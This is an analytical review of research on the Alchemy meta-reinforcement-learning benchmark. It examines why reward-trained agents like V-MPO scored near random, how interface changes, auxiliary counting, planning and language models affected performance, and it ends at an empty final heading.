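V-MPO had a better record than IMPALA when Wang and colleagues chose it. Song and colleagues had trained V-MPO agents with 24 different settings, each agent playing all 57 Atari games, and every one outscored the best IMPALA agent.

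For Alchemy, Wang and colleagues gave V-MPO a gated transformer, a more powerful memory than an LSTM. A transformer can look back at stored records of earlier steps instead of compressing them into one list, as an LSTM does, but ordinary transformers often did no better than random play in RL. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem by rearranging the layers and adding gates that control how much each layer changes its input. In one of the paper's tests, a robot had to discover a hidden sequence of pads by trial and error, and could then repeat the sequence for more reward. V-MPO agents with an LSTM did badly, while V-MPO agents with the gated transformer mastered the task almost immediately.

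V-MPO with a gated transformer could therefore already learn something within an episode and reuse it, which makes a simple lack of memory a less likely explanation for its results in Alchemy. However, an agent that remembers nothing scores very little on the pad task, whereas in Alchemy it scores about half as much as the ideal observer.

### Training and the head start in 3D

Wang and colleagues trained each agent for 20 billion steps. In the 3D game, an episode has 4,500 steps of four frames each, so the training covered 4.44 million episodes. Playing them without a break at normal speed would take about 84 years.

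For the symbolic version, they give a figure of one billion episodes. (They may have counted trials instead. A symbolic trial has 20 steps, so 20 billion steps make exactly one billion trials, or 100 million episodes.)

With either figure, the agents had plenty of practice. Even in 3D, each of the 167,424 chemistries would have come up about 27 times on average, so few test episodes can have used one the agent had never seen. The agents' difficulty was working out which chemistry applied in each episode.

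Neither agent scored above zero in the 3D game without help, so Wang and colleagues used kickstarting, in which a new agent learns partly by imitating one that has already trained. The method comes from *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018), which found that a student with several expert teachers needed almost ten times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and could go on to beat its final score by 42 per cent.

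In Alchemy, the teacher agents had trained on an easier version of the game, with a single fixed chemistry and extra rewards for each use of a potion. The student agents received a penalty when their action probabilities differed from the teacher's. For V-MPO, this penalty ended after 500 million steps, or 2.5 per cent of the training. The agent for the symbolic version trained from scratch.

Wang and colleagues then tested each agent on 1,000 episodes without changing its weights. They cleared the agents' memories between episodes but not between trials, so an agent could in principle use anything it saw in the first trial to help it in the tenth.

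### Scores close to random play

The normalized scores below follow from the averages that Wang and colleagues report.

| Agent | Version | Score per episode | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with an LSTM | 3D | 140.2 ± 1.5 | −0.04 |
| V-MPO with a gated transformer | 3D | 156.2 ± 1.6 | 0.08 |
| V-MPO with a gated transformer | Symbolic | 155.4 ± 1.6 | 0.07 |

IMPALA scored slightly below the random heuristic, but its score still reflects some skill, because IMPALA had to find its way around a table and the heuristic did not.

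In 3D, V-MPO earned 10.5 points more per episode than the random heuristic, or about one point per trial. The difference is almost five times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But an agent could gain a point per trial without learning anything about the current chemistry, for instance by starting with a stone already worth 1 instead of picking its first stone at random, as the random heuristic does.

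By a rough calculation, an agent that does not use the chemistry can need many more potions than one that does. On a full cube, a stone worth 1 is one step from the best corner, so an agent that knows the chemistry needs only one potion of the right colour. If every potion is equally likely to be any of the six colours, an agent that picks them at random needs 14 on average, because half of them do nothing and a third move the stone away from the best corner. A trial supplies only twelve potions for all three stones.

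### Removing vision and movement did not help

The agents might have failed because they couldn't work out the chemistry from small colour images or carry out the sequence of hundreds of movements needed to act on it. The symbolic version removes both difficulties.

V-MPO did no better in this version. Its score of 155.4 differs from its 3D score by less than the standard error of either, so vision and movement can't be the whole explanation.

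This result also makes kickstarting an unlikely cause. A teacher trained on only one chemistry might have passed on habits that didn't suit the others, but the symbolic agent had no teacher and reached the same score. Limited memory is also an unlikely cause, because a symbolic episode lasts only 200 steps, while Parisotto and colleagues' agents stored 512 steps in each layer.

### The agent revealed the chemistry but did not act on it

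When Wang and colleagues looked through recordings of symbolic games, the agent seemed to dip stones more or less at random until one reached a high value. They counted potions to check this impression. The agent used more potions than the ideal observer in the first trial, and it did not use fewer by the last trial, as the ideal observer did.

Constant potion use across trials doesn't prove that an agent is ignorant of the chemistry. In a later experiment, an agent that was given the true chemistry from the start also used about as many potions in the last trial as in the first, because it had nothing to discover, but it scored close to the ideal observer. The original agent's score was low, which suggests that it understood the chemistry no better in the tenth trial than in the first.

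Wang and colleagues used posterior entropy, the uncertainty that the agent's actions would leave an ideal observer, to show that the agent had the evidence it needed. Its actions effectively revealed the chemistry, so a player who knew the rules of the game and had watched the first few trials could have taken over and played well.

The agent itself did not benefit from this evidence, which it had probably produced by accident.

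The discount factor used in training may have discouraged experiments in the 3D game. Wang and colleagues list it as 0.99, so a reward counts for 1 per cent less with each step of delay. A 3D trial lasts 450 agent steps, and 0.99⁴⁵⁰ is about 0.01, so a reward one trial later counts for about 1 per cent of its value. An agent trained this way has almost no incentive to test a potion now for the sake of the next trial. In the symbolic version, where a trial has 20 steps, the same reward keeps about 82 per cent of its value. The discount factor therefore doesn't explain the symbolic result, or why an agent in either version would ignore evidence it already had.

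### No sign that the agent used the potion pairs

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the symbolic agent had learned that potion colours come in pairs with opposite effects. They used a method from cognitive science, in which researchers compare a person's or an animal's choices with the predictions of several models.

Two hand-written policies each keep track of which chemistries are still possible, predict which stones every available action would leave on the table, and add up the values of those stones. Both look only one step ahead and usually choose the action with the highest total. They differ only in that one takes the pairs into account when it updates its beliefs.

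Suppose a green potion has just turned a purple stone blue and raised its value. The policy that uses the pairs predicts that red would undo the change, so it is unlikely to dip the blue stone in red. The other policy is as likely to choose red as any other untested colour. If an agent uses red on blue stones as readily as other untested potions, the second policy assigns the agent's actions a higher probability.

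The policy with knowledge of the pairs was much better at predicting the ideal observer's actions. The policy without that knowledge was better at predicting the actions of both the random heuristic and V-MPO.

The comparison shows only that V-MPO's actions didn't reflect knowledge of the pairs. It doesn't show that V-MPO reasoned about the chemistry without that knowledge, because the second policy also describes the random heuristic better than the first does, and the random heuristic has no beliefs. The comparison covers just one of the five regularities, although the potion counts and the score give little reason to think that the agent used the others.

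### Giving the agent the missing information

Wang and colleagues studied the failing V-MPO agent by adding things to it until it succeeded, the reverse of the common method of removing parts from a successful agent until it fails. Some additions gave the agent information during the test itself that a normal player doesn't have. Others changed only the training.

| Addition | What it provides | Privileged at test time? |
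|---|---|---|
| True chemistry | The hidden rules, written as 28 zeros and ones | Yes |
| Belief state | The chemistries still possible, as the ideal observer would calculate them | Yes |
| Symbolic observations in 3D | The exact features of the stones and potions on the table | Yes |
| Predicting object counts | An extra training task: how many stones and potions of each kind are present | No |
| Predicting the chemistry | An extra training task: what the hidden rules are | No |

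Wang and colleagues trained five to eight copies of the agent for each condition. They show the scores as bar charts without printing the numbers.

In the symbolic version, the agent that received the true chemistry scored very close to the ideal observer. Planning was therefore not the main obstacle. The agent could choose good sequences of potions once it knew what they did, so it could exploit causal structure that it had not discovered itself.

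The belief state gives the agent less information than the true chemistry. It contains only what a perfect reasoner could work out from the agent's own observations, and at the start of an episode many chemistries are still possible. The agent still has to run experiments to narrow them down, but it no longer has to interpret the results. With the belief state, the agent scored somewhat lower than with the true chemistry but far higher than with neither. It also used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, and the policy with built-in knowledge of the pairs now predicted its actions better.

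This suggests that the original agent mainly struggled to turn the results of its actions into a usable summary of what was still possible. When a program supplied that summary, the same kind of agent learned to behave much more like the ideal observer.

### A second obstacle in the 3D game

The same two additions helped less in 3D. Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. The 3D game requires much longer sequences of actions, so the agent might have known what to do but failed to carry it out. Or it might have been unable to connect the information about the chemistry with what it saw. An agent can use the fact that green potions turn purple stones blue only if it can identify those potions and stones in an image.

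To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues gave the 3D agent the symbolic observations as well as the images, though it still had to move around and handle the objects. The symbolic observations alone did not improve its score, which stayed close to the random heuristic's. When the agent also received the true chemistry or the belief state, its score rose to about the level seen in the symbolic game.

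The agent could now act on the information despite the long sequences of movements, so the problem had been connecting the chemistry with the images. The 3D agent therefore faced two obstacles, and removing only one was not enough. This explains how the symbolic version could fail to improve the original score even though vision was a difficulty.

### Training the agent to count

Each of the last two additions gives the agent a second task during training rather than extra input. In the counting task, it has to report how many stones currently have each size, colour, shape and value (13 numbers) and how many potions of each colour are left (6 numbers). In the other task, it has to report the 28 digits that describe the true chemistry. Errors on these tasks add to the training loss, so they change the network's internal representations. At test time, the agent plays from its ordinary observations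 alone.

In the symbolic version, the agent trained to count came close to the ideal observer's score with no other help. Its potion use and the uncertainty about the chemistry both fell over the episode. It was the only agent in the study to reach what Wang and colleagues call respectable meta-learning performance without privileged information at test time.

The correct counts add no new information, even in training, because the symbolic observation already includes the features of every stone and potion. The agent had the same observations, rewards, kind of memory and learning algorithm as the one that scored 155. The original agent must therefore have had everything it needed to learn the structure, but training on reward alone didn't lead it to use what it had.

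Predicting the chemistry helped much less than counting, even though the chemistry is what the agent has to discover. Wang and colleagues report that training was slower and that results varied more between copies of the agent. They suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as hard as playing the game well, so the agent can't learn it first and then build on it. Counting is easy to learn and produces representations that are useful for many purposes.

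This task reveals nothing at test time, but it uses privileged information in training because the correct answers are the hidden rules. In 3D, the counting task also uses information from the simulator, since the agent may not see every object.

Training the agent to count also improved its 3D scores, but they remained poor without privileged input. The best 3D results came from combining counting with the true chemistry or the belief state. Once the agent had trained to count, adding the symbolic observations made little difference. Learning to count seems to have given it much of what those observations provided, which fits the earlier finding that the agent had trouble relating the chemistry to its images.

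### How far the result reaches

The experiments are strong evidence that these agents, which were trained on reward and given a head start in 3D, did not use the structure available in their observations. The low score, the constant potion use and the model comparison all support this conclusion, and the entropy result rules out a lack of evidence as the explanation.

These results do not show that deep RL cannot learn such structure. The agent trained to count was a deep RL agent with an extra task, and Pinon and colleagues later reported significant improvements on symbolic Alchemy with an agent that plans.

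An early version of the paper concluded that Alchemy is "hard, and hard for the right reasons", meaning that agents have to learn structure and infer the hidden state. The success of counting makes this only partly convincing. Counting has nothing to do with cause and effect, so if it removes most of the difficulty, a low score may reflect a poor representation of the objects as well as an inability to reason about the chemistry. The additions help to distinguish these causes to some extent, which is not possible from the score alone.

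A more thorough search of training settings might also have changed the result. Wang and colleagues tried only two or three values for a few settings, partly because each run took so much computation. A single V-MPO experiment on the symbolic version used 1.4 million hours of processor time, or about 160 years on a single core, plus time on specialized chips. They point out that both agents were designed for quite different tasks, and they expected agents built for meta-learning to need much less data.

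Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they analysed only V-MPO in depth. They report only a score for IMPALA, so it is unclear whether IMPALA failed for the same reasons. Its score is consistent with either random dipping or a better strategy carried out poorly.

Wang and colleagues tested human players only informally and give no scores, so the paper offers little basis for comparing the agents with people. It is unknown how far above 155 points a practised player would score.

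## Whether the fault lay in the learner, the interface or the planning

V-MPO scored about ten points more than random play on the symbolic game, although its own actions had revealed the chemistry. There are at least three possible explanations. Training on reward alone may not lead a network to work out the rules. The interface may be at fault, because its actions refer to potions by number rather than colour. Or the agent may have needed to plan by simulating sequences of actions before choosing one, which V-MPO does not do.

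If the interface is at fault, even a modest agent should do well once its actions name colours. If planning is at fault, an agent that searches ahead should do well with the original interface. If the learner is at fault, a different kind of training should be enough by itself. V-MPO succeeded after it also learned to count objects, which fits the last prediction. Later work tested the other two.

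### Why numbered potions are hard to learn about

In the original symbolic game, the agent acts by choosing a stone and one of twelve numbered slots, and new potions fill the slots at every trial. To use what it learned about green potions, the agent must find a slot that now holds one and choose that slot's number.

A standard network has a separate output for each action, so it may have to learn the link between colour and number many times. With three stones, twelve slots and six colours, there are 3 × 12 × 6 = 216 combinations. If actions are specified by colour, there are only 3 × 6 = 18, and each keeps its meaning for the whole episode.

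The agent also needs two skills that are of little use without each other, knowing which colour is in which slot and remembering what the colours do. An agent that learns only from reward may therefore have little incentive to acquire either skill. This is an inference from the design of the game, but the experiments below fit it.

### A small agent that chose potions by colour

In 2021, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained an agent much smaller than the V-MPO agent on a single graphics card. It combines an LSTM with an episodic memory of up to 150 entries, enough for a whole episode in their version of the game. Each entry records a stone's features, the colour of the potion, the reward and the stone's features afterwards. A transformer block compares the current situation with these entries and passes a summary to the LSTM.

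They also changed the interface. The observation gives the number of potions left of each colour instead of listing the twelve potion slots, which shortens it from 39 numbers to 21. Each action specifies a stone and a potion colour, and a small program picks any available potion of that colour, which reduces the number of actions from 40 to 22.

With both changes, the agent scored 272.85, or 0.92 on the normalized scale. AlKhamissi and colleagues then restored the original interface piece by piece and retrained the agent each time. With the original observations, it scored 243.83. When the actions also went back to numbered slots, the score fell to 156.34, almost exactly V-MPO's. Storing memories in the original format as well made little difference (158.91).

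The numbered actions therefore lowered the agent's score by about 87 points, while the original observations lowered it by 29. No run combined colour counts as observations with slot numbers as actions. An agent in such a run could not have played well, because the counts don't show which slot holds which colour.

### How fair the comparison with V-MPO is

The small agent had some advantages over V-MPO. Its trials lasted 15 steps instead of 20, and it received penalties during training. It lost 0.2 points for using a potion that had no effect, and 1 point for choosing a colour that had run out, choosing a stone already in the cauldron, or using the same colour twice in a row on one stone. The last penalty reveals that a second dose of the same colour never does anything.

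Without the penalties, the agent scored 236.06, so the penalties account for about 37 of the 117 points by which the full agent beat V-MPO. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that exploration during training is a bottleneck, because the agent needs varied enough experience to learn from.

The shorter trials probably matter less. A player never needs more than 15 actions in a trial, and the ideal observer scored 284.42 in these experiments, the same as in the original ones.

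The agent failed when it had to choose potions by number, even though it presumably still had the advantages of short trials and penalties. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe only the encoding as different in those runs, so comparing versions of the small agent gives much better evidence about the interface than comparing the small agent with V-MPO.

However, the paper reports only one set of training settings, which may suit the colour version better. For example, the discount factor started at 0.7, which makes a reward 15 steps away almost worthless, and was raised to 0.95 only after the agent had stopped improving.

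### An agent that stopped using its memory

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the trained agent with its episodic memory left empty. Its score fell from 272.85 to 168.88, so the agent relied heavily on what it had stored. They didn't retrain the agent without the memory, so the result does not show how well an agent could learn to play with the LSTM alone.

With numbered actions, emptying the memory barely changed the agent's score, which was 156.34 with its memory and 156.70 without. The memory still recorded potions by colour, so it held the relevant facts in a convenient form, but the agent didn't use them. This result would be expected if the agent couldn't find the potion of a given colour, since remembering that colour's effect would then be useless.

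### What the successful agent had learned

A score of 0.92 suggests that the colour version of the agent had learned most of the game. To check, AlKhamissi and colleagues counted how often it used a potion when earlier results implied that the potion would do nothing. For instance, a player who has seen an orange potion enlarge a stone should never try yellow on a small one.

Of the four tests of this kind, one covered the potion pairs and another covered the rule that each colour always pushes stones in the same direction. The other two checked whether the agent repeated a potion that had already failed on an identical stone, one for any failure and the other for failures caused by a missing edge. The ideal observer made no mistakes on any test. The agent made far fewer mistakes than the random heuristic, but still made many with the pairs and the directions.

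In the transformer block, 15.6 per cent of units were active for one colour and responded in the opposite way to its partner. So the network represented the pairs to some extent, but the agent's play did not reliably reflect them.

Individual units distinguished the corners of the cube only by the stone's value. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the agent treated the cube as a square, with one corner for each of the four possible values. That would explain why it had difficulty when edges were missing, because two stones of equal value can then need different potions. In episodes with no missing edges, the agent scored 309.90 against the ideal observer's 313.31, a gap of about 3 points compared with 12 overall.

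The agent adapted within an episode. In the first trial it tried many potions that had no effect, and by the last it mostly used potions that improved a stone. It fell behind the ideal observer mainly in the early trials, especially the first. As calculated earlier, an agent that played the first trial at random and the other nine perfectly would earn about 274 points, so a score of 273 could still come from an agent that experiments quite poorly.

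### Searching ahead with a learned model

In 2022, Pinon and colleagues tested the planning explanation in symbolic Alchemy. They kept the usual 20 steps per trial and describe no change to the numbered potions. Their agent combines a transformer that predicts what will happen next with a search program that uses these predictions to choose actions.

The transformer learned from one million episodes of random play, while V-MPO trained on at least 100 million episodes. At each step, the transformer receives the episode so far and predicts the next observation and reward. Its input doesn't include the chemistry, so it must infer some of it from earlier results to predict what a potion will do.

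To choose an action, the program builds a tree of possible futures. Each expansion of the tree has three parts:

1. The program follows a promising branch until it reaches an action it has not yet tried there.
2. It samples three possible results of that action from the transformer and merges any that are identical.
3. It uses the predicted rewards to update its estimates for the actions that led to that point.

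The program has not learned which actions or positions are good, so it starts by treating all actions alike and gives unexplored futures a value of zero.

The agent's score rose with the number of expansions per move, from 79.3 with 100 expansions, well below the random heuristic, to 161.8 with 500, 207.1 with 1,250 and 251.5 with 10,000. The transformer was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from more search.

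The very low score at 100 expansions is probably due to shallow search. With 40 possible actions, 100 expansions allow an average of only two or three per action. The program will easily find the 1 point available from turning in a stone now, but it will often miss a sequence of three potions that would raise the stone's value to 15.

The numbered slots also enlarge the search. There are 40³ = 64,000 sequences of three actions, but there would be only 22³ = 10,648 if actions named colours. Two green potions have the same effect on a stone, yet the program explores them as separate branches, so some of its computation goes to duplicates that the interface creates.

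Pinon and colleagues conclude that the returns from extra search diminish too quickly for the agent to reach the ideal observer's score, but their figures don't clearly show this. Doubling the expansions from 5,000 to 10,000 added 22 points, more than either of the two previous doublings (13 and 9). They also tuned the search settings only for 1,250 expansions. Even at that level, 250 episodes took three hours.

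### Whether V-MPO failed because it could not plan

V-MPO had no search program, but it played almost as well as the ideal observer when Wang and colleagues gave it the true chemistry. The lack of a search program therefore does not seem to explain its failure.

The two agents also learned from different feedback. The predictive transformer got feedback after every potion on whether it had predicted that potion's effect correctly. V-MPO got feedback only from rewards, which arrived when a stone went into the cauldron and depended on everything the agent had done to the stone. Pinon and colleagues' agent needed search because it had no other way to turn predictions into actions, so its success doesn't show that V-MPO needed search too.

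When Pinon and colleagues replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, the part of the prediction error that comes from not knowing the chemistry rose from 0.066 to 0.11. A transformer therefore seems better suited to working out the rules, but V-MPO also used one, so the architecture can't explain why it failed.

### Learning the rules from examples

Two other experiments support the view that transformers can learn Alchemy's structure if they are trained on prediction. In *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration*, Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt (2023) used a simplified game with one stone and six potions, each with its own fixed effect. Only the missing edges changed between episodes. They trained a transformer on random play in 88 of the 109 possible graphs, using the true graph as the target. It learned to estimate the probability that each of the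 twelve edges exists.

To act, the agent draws one possible graph according to these probabilities, finds the shortest route to the best stone and takes the first step. It then updates the probabilities and draws again, which is a form of Thompson sampling. On ten graphs that it had never seen, it reached about 90 per cent of the optimal reward within 100 steps. An agent with exact Bayesian inference reached almost 100 per cent. (These percentages are not normalized scores, because they don't subtract what random play would earn.)

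In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training V-MPO to predict the chemistry helped much less than training it to count. Jiang and colleagues' result suggests that predicting hidden rules is not in itself too hard for a transformer. But their task was easier, because the potions' effects never changed, there was much less to infer, and the network did not have to learn to act at the same time.

The second experiment tested prediction without action. Saha and colleagues gave a small transformer, with about 2 million parameters, examples of what potions do in one chemistry and had it predict another result. In one version, the examples left out both colours of a pair, so the network had to infer their effects from the rest of the cube. It learned to do this for chemistries not used in training.

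The network first learned to restrict its answers to the eight stones that occur in the current chemistry. It then began to favour stones one step away from the starting stone, which it could recognize partly by their values, and only later learned to choose the right one. It also learned to combine single potions into longer sequences more easily than to work out single effects from the results of sequences. All these chemistries had complete cubes, and the examples named potions by colour.

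### Choosing experiments and varying the tasks

Two further studies, on exploration and the variety of training tasks, both changed Alchemy so much that their results can't be compared with the scores above.

*Fast Task Adaptation in Meta Reinforcement Learning via Latent Hypothesis-Planned Exploration* (Jacobson, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should choose its experiments. With the paper's method, HyPE, the agent first learns a separate model of each of six chemistries. In a new chemistry, it looks for a sequence of actions for which the six models' predictions differ most, carries it out, and adopts the model that predicted the results best.

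In one Alchemy example, the player has to turn a grey stone into a diamond under one of two possible chemistries. The quickest route starts with a red potion in both, so using red reveals little about which chemistry applies. A blue potion produces gold in one and iron in the other, so an agent that doesn't know the chemistry should try blue first.

In the version with three stone features, HyPE picked the closest model in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 7 for an agent that explored at random. Guessing among six models would succeed about 7 times in 40, so random exploration seems to have been almost useless. With four features, the numbers were 26 and 11. Identifying the right model did not always lead to a good result. In the four-feature version, 13 HyPE trials reached a normalized reward above 0.8, against 9 with random exploration. (This is the study's own scale, not the normalized score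 used here.)

Jacobson and colleagues also present a proof that planned experiments make errors exponentially rarer. The proof divides an upper bound on one error rate by an upper bound on the other, which does not bound the ratio of the actual rates. Their experimental results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

Their game has a single stone, which the agent sees as a sentence such as "The mineral is sharp, colorful, and dark". Each potion affects the same feature in every chemistry, rewards range from −1 to 1, and each action reduces the reward by 0.05. The results show that choosing experiments well can matter a great deal when few actions are informative. V-MPO already had the evidence it needed, so choosing experiments was not its main problem.

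Costales and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, studied what to do when a task generator rarely produces varied tasks. They altered symbolic Alchemy so that eight binary settings control each coordinate of a stone's starting state, and the coordinate is 1 only if all eight are 1. If each setting is 1 half the time, this happens in one draw out of 256, so nearly all stones start in the same corner of the cube.

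DIVA repeatedly mutates these settings and collects tasks that differ in how varied the stones are and how far they start from the best corner. Agents trained on these tasks did much better on ordinary, varied stones than agents trained on random draws from the altered generator. They also did better than agents trained on tasks from two established selection methods, even though those methods used three times as many environment steps.

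Costales and Nikolaidis show their Alchemy results only as curves, and they trained their agents for 4.8 million steps, compared with 20 billion for V-MPO. Their study shows that a lack of variety can hold an agent back, but it doesn't explain V-MPO's failure, since the standard generator already produces varied stones and chemistries.

### What the comparable scores imply together

The table below gives the scores from the full symbolic game. The normalized scores all use Wang and colleagues' values for the random heuristic and the ideal observer.

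| Agent | How actions refer to potions | Score | Normalized score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heuristic | Slot | 145.7 | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| V-MPO | Slot | 155.4 | 0.07 | Wang and colleagues |
| Small agent, original interface | Slot | 158.91 | 0.10 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
| Small agent, original interface, memory by colour | Slot | 156.34 | 0.08 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
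| Small agent, original observations | Colour | 243.83 | 0.71 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
| Small agent, colour throughout | Colour | 272.85 | 0.92 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
| The same, without penalties | Colour | 236.06 | 0.65 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
| The same, with penalties but empty memory | Colour | 168.88 | 0.17 | AlKhamissi and colleagues |
| Learned model, 100 expansions | Slot | 79.3 | −0.48 | Pinon and colleagues |
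| Learned model, 500 expansions | Slot | 161.8 | 0.12 | Pinon and colleagues |
| Learned model, 1,250 expansions | Slot | 207.1 | 0.44 | Pinon and colleagues |
| Learned model, 2,500 expansions | Slot | 220.5 | 0.54 | Pinon and colleagues |
| Learned model, 5,000 expansions | Slot | 229.5 | 0.60 | Pinon and colleagues |
| Learned model, 10,000 expansions | Slot | 251.5 | 0.76 | Pinon and colleagues |
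| Ideal observer | Slot | 284.4 | 1 | Wang and colleagues |

V-MPO and the small agent differ greatly in size, memory and training, but both scored within about 13 points of the random heuristic when they chose potions by slot number and learned from reward alone. Changing either condition alone produced a much better result. The small agent succeeded with colour-based actions while still learning from reward alone. V-MPO with the counting task and Pinon and colleagues' agent both succeeded while choosing by slot number, but their networks also learned to predict something other than reward.

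The fault therefore most likely lay in both the learner and the interface. The numbered slots hide a simple regularity, and reward alone was too weak a signal for these agents to find it. Planning seems the least likely cause, because V-MPO played well once it was given the chemistry.

This also helps explain why counting helped V-MPO so much. The counts included the number of potions left of each colour, and AlKhamissi and colleagues put these six numbers into their agent's observations. To count the green potions, a network has to recognize green in every slot, which is much of what it needs to choose a green potion.

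Even with the counting task, V-MPO still had to learn which slot number to choose, a step that the colour-based interface removes. Removing that step was the part of the interface that mattered most for the small agent. Perhaps V-MPO's larger network could learn the step once it represented the colours properly. Two experiments would help to settle the question: adding the counting task to the small agent with numbered slots, and giving V-MPO colour-based actions without the counting task. Neither group reports having tried either experiment.

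No published agent seems to have learned to play Alchemy well on the original interface from reward alone. The nearest later success is Pinon and colleagues' agent, which learned by prediction. Other attempts changed the interface again. For example, *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) has language models play Alchemy through text.

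## Language models playing Alchemy

All the agents described so far trained on Alchemy or a variant of it. A language model can play from a written description instead, because it has already learned to follow instructions and reason in words. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini on a text version of the game without training them on it. Most of these models did not improve across trials until the researchers had them write a summary after each one.

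The first version of the study, *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?*, did not include Alchemy. It tested the older Gemini 1.5 on a simpler task called Feature World, where the model chose its experiments almost perfectly.

### Near-optimal experiments in Feature World

In Feature World, the model picks up objects one at a time, and each earns a reward of 0 or 1. In the easier version, a single property earns the reward, such as being red or being a box. In the harder version, objects also have textures, and only a combination of two properties earns the reward. If a blue toy earns nothing in the easier version, neither "blue" nor "toy" can be the answer, so the best next choice is an object with neither property, such as a yellow sphere. Once a red box earns the reward, the model should change only the colour or only the shape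 to find out which one earned it.

Sawyer and colleagues counted how many objects a model picked before a perfect reasoner would have had enough evidence to name the answer. Like posterior entropy in Alchemy, this measures the evidence a model gathers, not the conclusions it draws. When the reward depended on one property, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash both came close to a policy that always picks the most informative object. When it depended on two, they did much better than random choice but fell short of the best policy.

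Gemini did better in the harder version when given a strategy to follow, so part of its difficulty had been working one out. The remaining gap grew with the number of colours, and Sawyer and colleagues attribute this to limits on the model's use of its memory.

In a 3D version, a person followed Gemini 1.5 Pro's instructions, placing objects in a machine that accepted or rejected them. The model needed about two objects to gather enough evidence, as the optimal strategy did, while random choice needed four. But its final answers were significantly more accurate than answers based on random choices only when the researchers excluded the episodes in which it had misread the video.

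### Alchemy in words

The text version of Alchemy keeps the ten trials of up to 20 steps. At each step, the model reads a list of the potions and a list of the stones with their features and values. It then writes what it observed, its reasoning and its next action, such as putting stone 0 in potion 0. It can also end the trial early.

The potions still have slot numbers, which caused AlKhamissi and colleagues' small agent to fail. But the list gives each potion's colour next to its number, so a model that can read a list should find a green one easily.

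Sawyer and colleagues chose the hardest setting, in which some edges of the cube can be missing, but their prompt mentions only two sizes, two colours and two shapes. This suggests that the cube is never turned, which would leave at most 109 × 48 × 8 = 41,856 chemistries, a quarter of the original number.

The main prompt contains instructions for playing and a warning that "there might be more rules to the game than mentioned here". In some conditions, the model also receives the highest and lowest values a stone can have, the potion pairs, and the rule that identical stones have the same value and respond to a given colour in the same way. V-MPO could have learned this kind of information in training, and none of it reveals the current chemistry.

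Alchemy is harder than Feature World because of its prompts as well as its length, which complicates the comparison between them. In Feature World, the model is given the kind of rule to look for and the goal of finding it in as few steps as possible. In Alchemy, its goal is to earn points, and without the prior information it also has to work out what kinds of rule there might be.

### Results with and without summaries

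The four main conditions varied whether the model had prior information and whether it wrote summaries. In the conditions without summaries, the model saw everything that had happened in the episode. In the others, it wrote a summary at the end of each trial, based on that trial and its previous summary. In later trials, it saw only the latest summary and the events of the current trial.

Sawyer and colleagues compared the models with an oracle and with a memoryless heuristic that never puts a stone of negative value in the cauldron. They say a model meta-learns if it improves across the trials of an episode, which corresponds to the inner loop of meta-RL. They also measured how far potion use fell by subtracting the average for the last five trials from the number used in the first trial.

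Sawyer and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 first and Claude 3.7 second, with ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini struggling most. They show the scores in charts without printing the numbers. The models could improve across trials with summaries but generally had difficulty doing so without them.

The models also differed in how much they needed the prior information. The table shows the results without summaries when the researchers removed parts of that information from the prompt.

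| Model | One part removed | All three parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Little or no loss | Slight loss |
| Claude 3.7 | No loss | Large loss |
| o4-mini | Moderate loss without the pairs, slight loss without either of the others | Moderate loss |
| ChatGPT-4o | Large loss, to a score not significantly different from the heuristic's | Large loss |

Each result comes from only ten episodes, so small differences mean little. In the original game, the ideal observer's standard error of 1.6 points over 1,000 episodes implies a spread of about 50 points between episodes. With ten episodes, the standard error would be about 16 points, or more than a tenth of the distance between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. (Comparing players on the same episodes would reduce this.)

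Summaries raised Gemini 2.5's score only slightly, because it was already high, but its potion use fell significantly more with summaries than the other models' did. These results are compatible because efficient experimenting adds little to the total score, even in the original game.

When Claude had the prior information, it surprisingly put at least one stone of negative value in the cauldron in 20 to 25 per cent of trials. Sawyer and colleagues could not explain this mistake. Each such stone subtracts only 1 or 3 points, so Claude could still score well.

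Showing a model examples of good play did not reliably help. ChatGPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash received up to four examples, each a first trial that Gemini 2.5 Pro had played under another chemistry. Potions had different effects in those trials, so the models could learn only general strategy from them. Flash improved slightly, and ChatGPT-4o got worse with one or two examples.

### One episode played by Gemini 2.5

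Sawyer and colleagues print parts of an episode that Gemini 2.5 played with summaries but no prior information. The model first dipped a small purple pointy stone worth −1 into a pink potion, reasoning that it had little to lose, but nothing happened.

Its first summary was partly wrong. It listed four kinds of stone as sharing the highest value seen so far, 1, but one of them, the large blue pointy stone, turned out to be worth 15. This means that another on the list, the small purple round stone, must be worth −3.

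By the fifth trial, Gemini had corrected this. It first cashed in a stone already worth 15. It then used one yellow and one green potion to raise a large purple round stone from −1 to 15, and cashed that in too.

The third stone was worth −1, and Gemini lacked the potions to improve it. Gemini decided to test a red potion on this stone "to gather more data". In this respect, it looked further ahead than Alchemy's ideal observer, which plans one trial at a time. But Gemini's notes already described what red potions do, so it could learn little from the test.

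The summary of the fifth trial still listed pink potions as having no effect, although it also included the fact that turquoise makes small purple stones large. Pink is the opposite of turquoise, so it must make large purple stones small. Gemini had apparently tried pink only on stones it could not change. The mistake probably lost few points, because the best stone was large. Alchemy does not score such statements, whereas CausaLab, a newer environment, requires the agent to give the causal answer itself.

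### Why writing a summary might help

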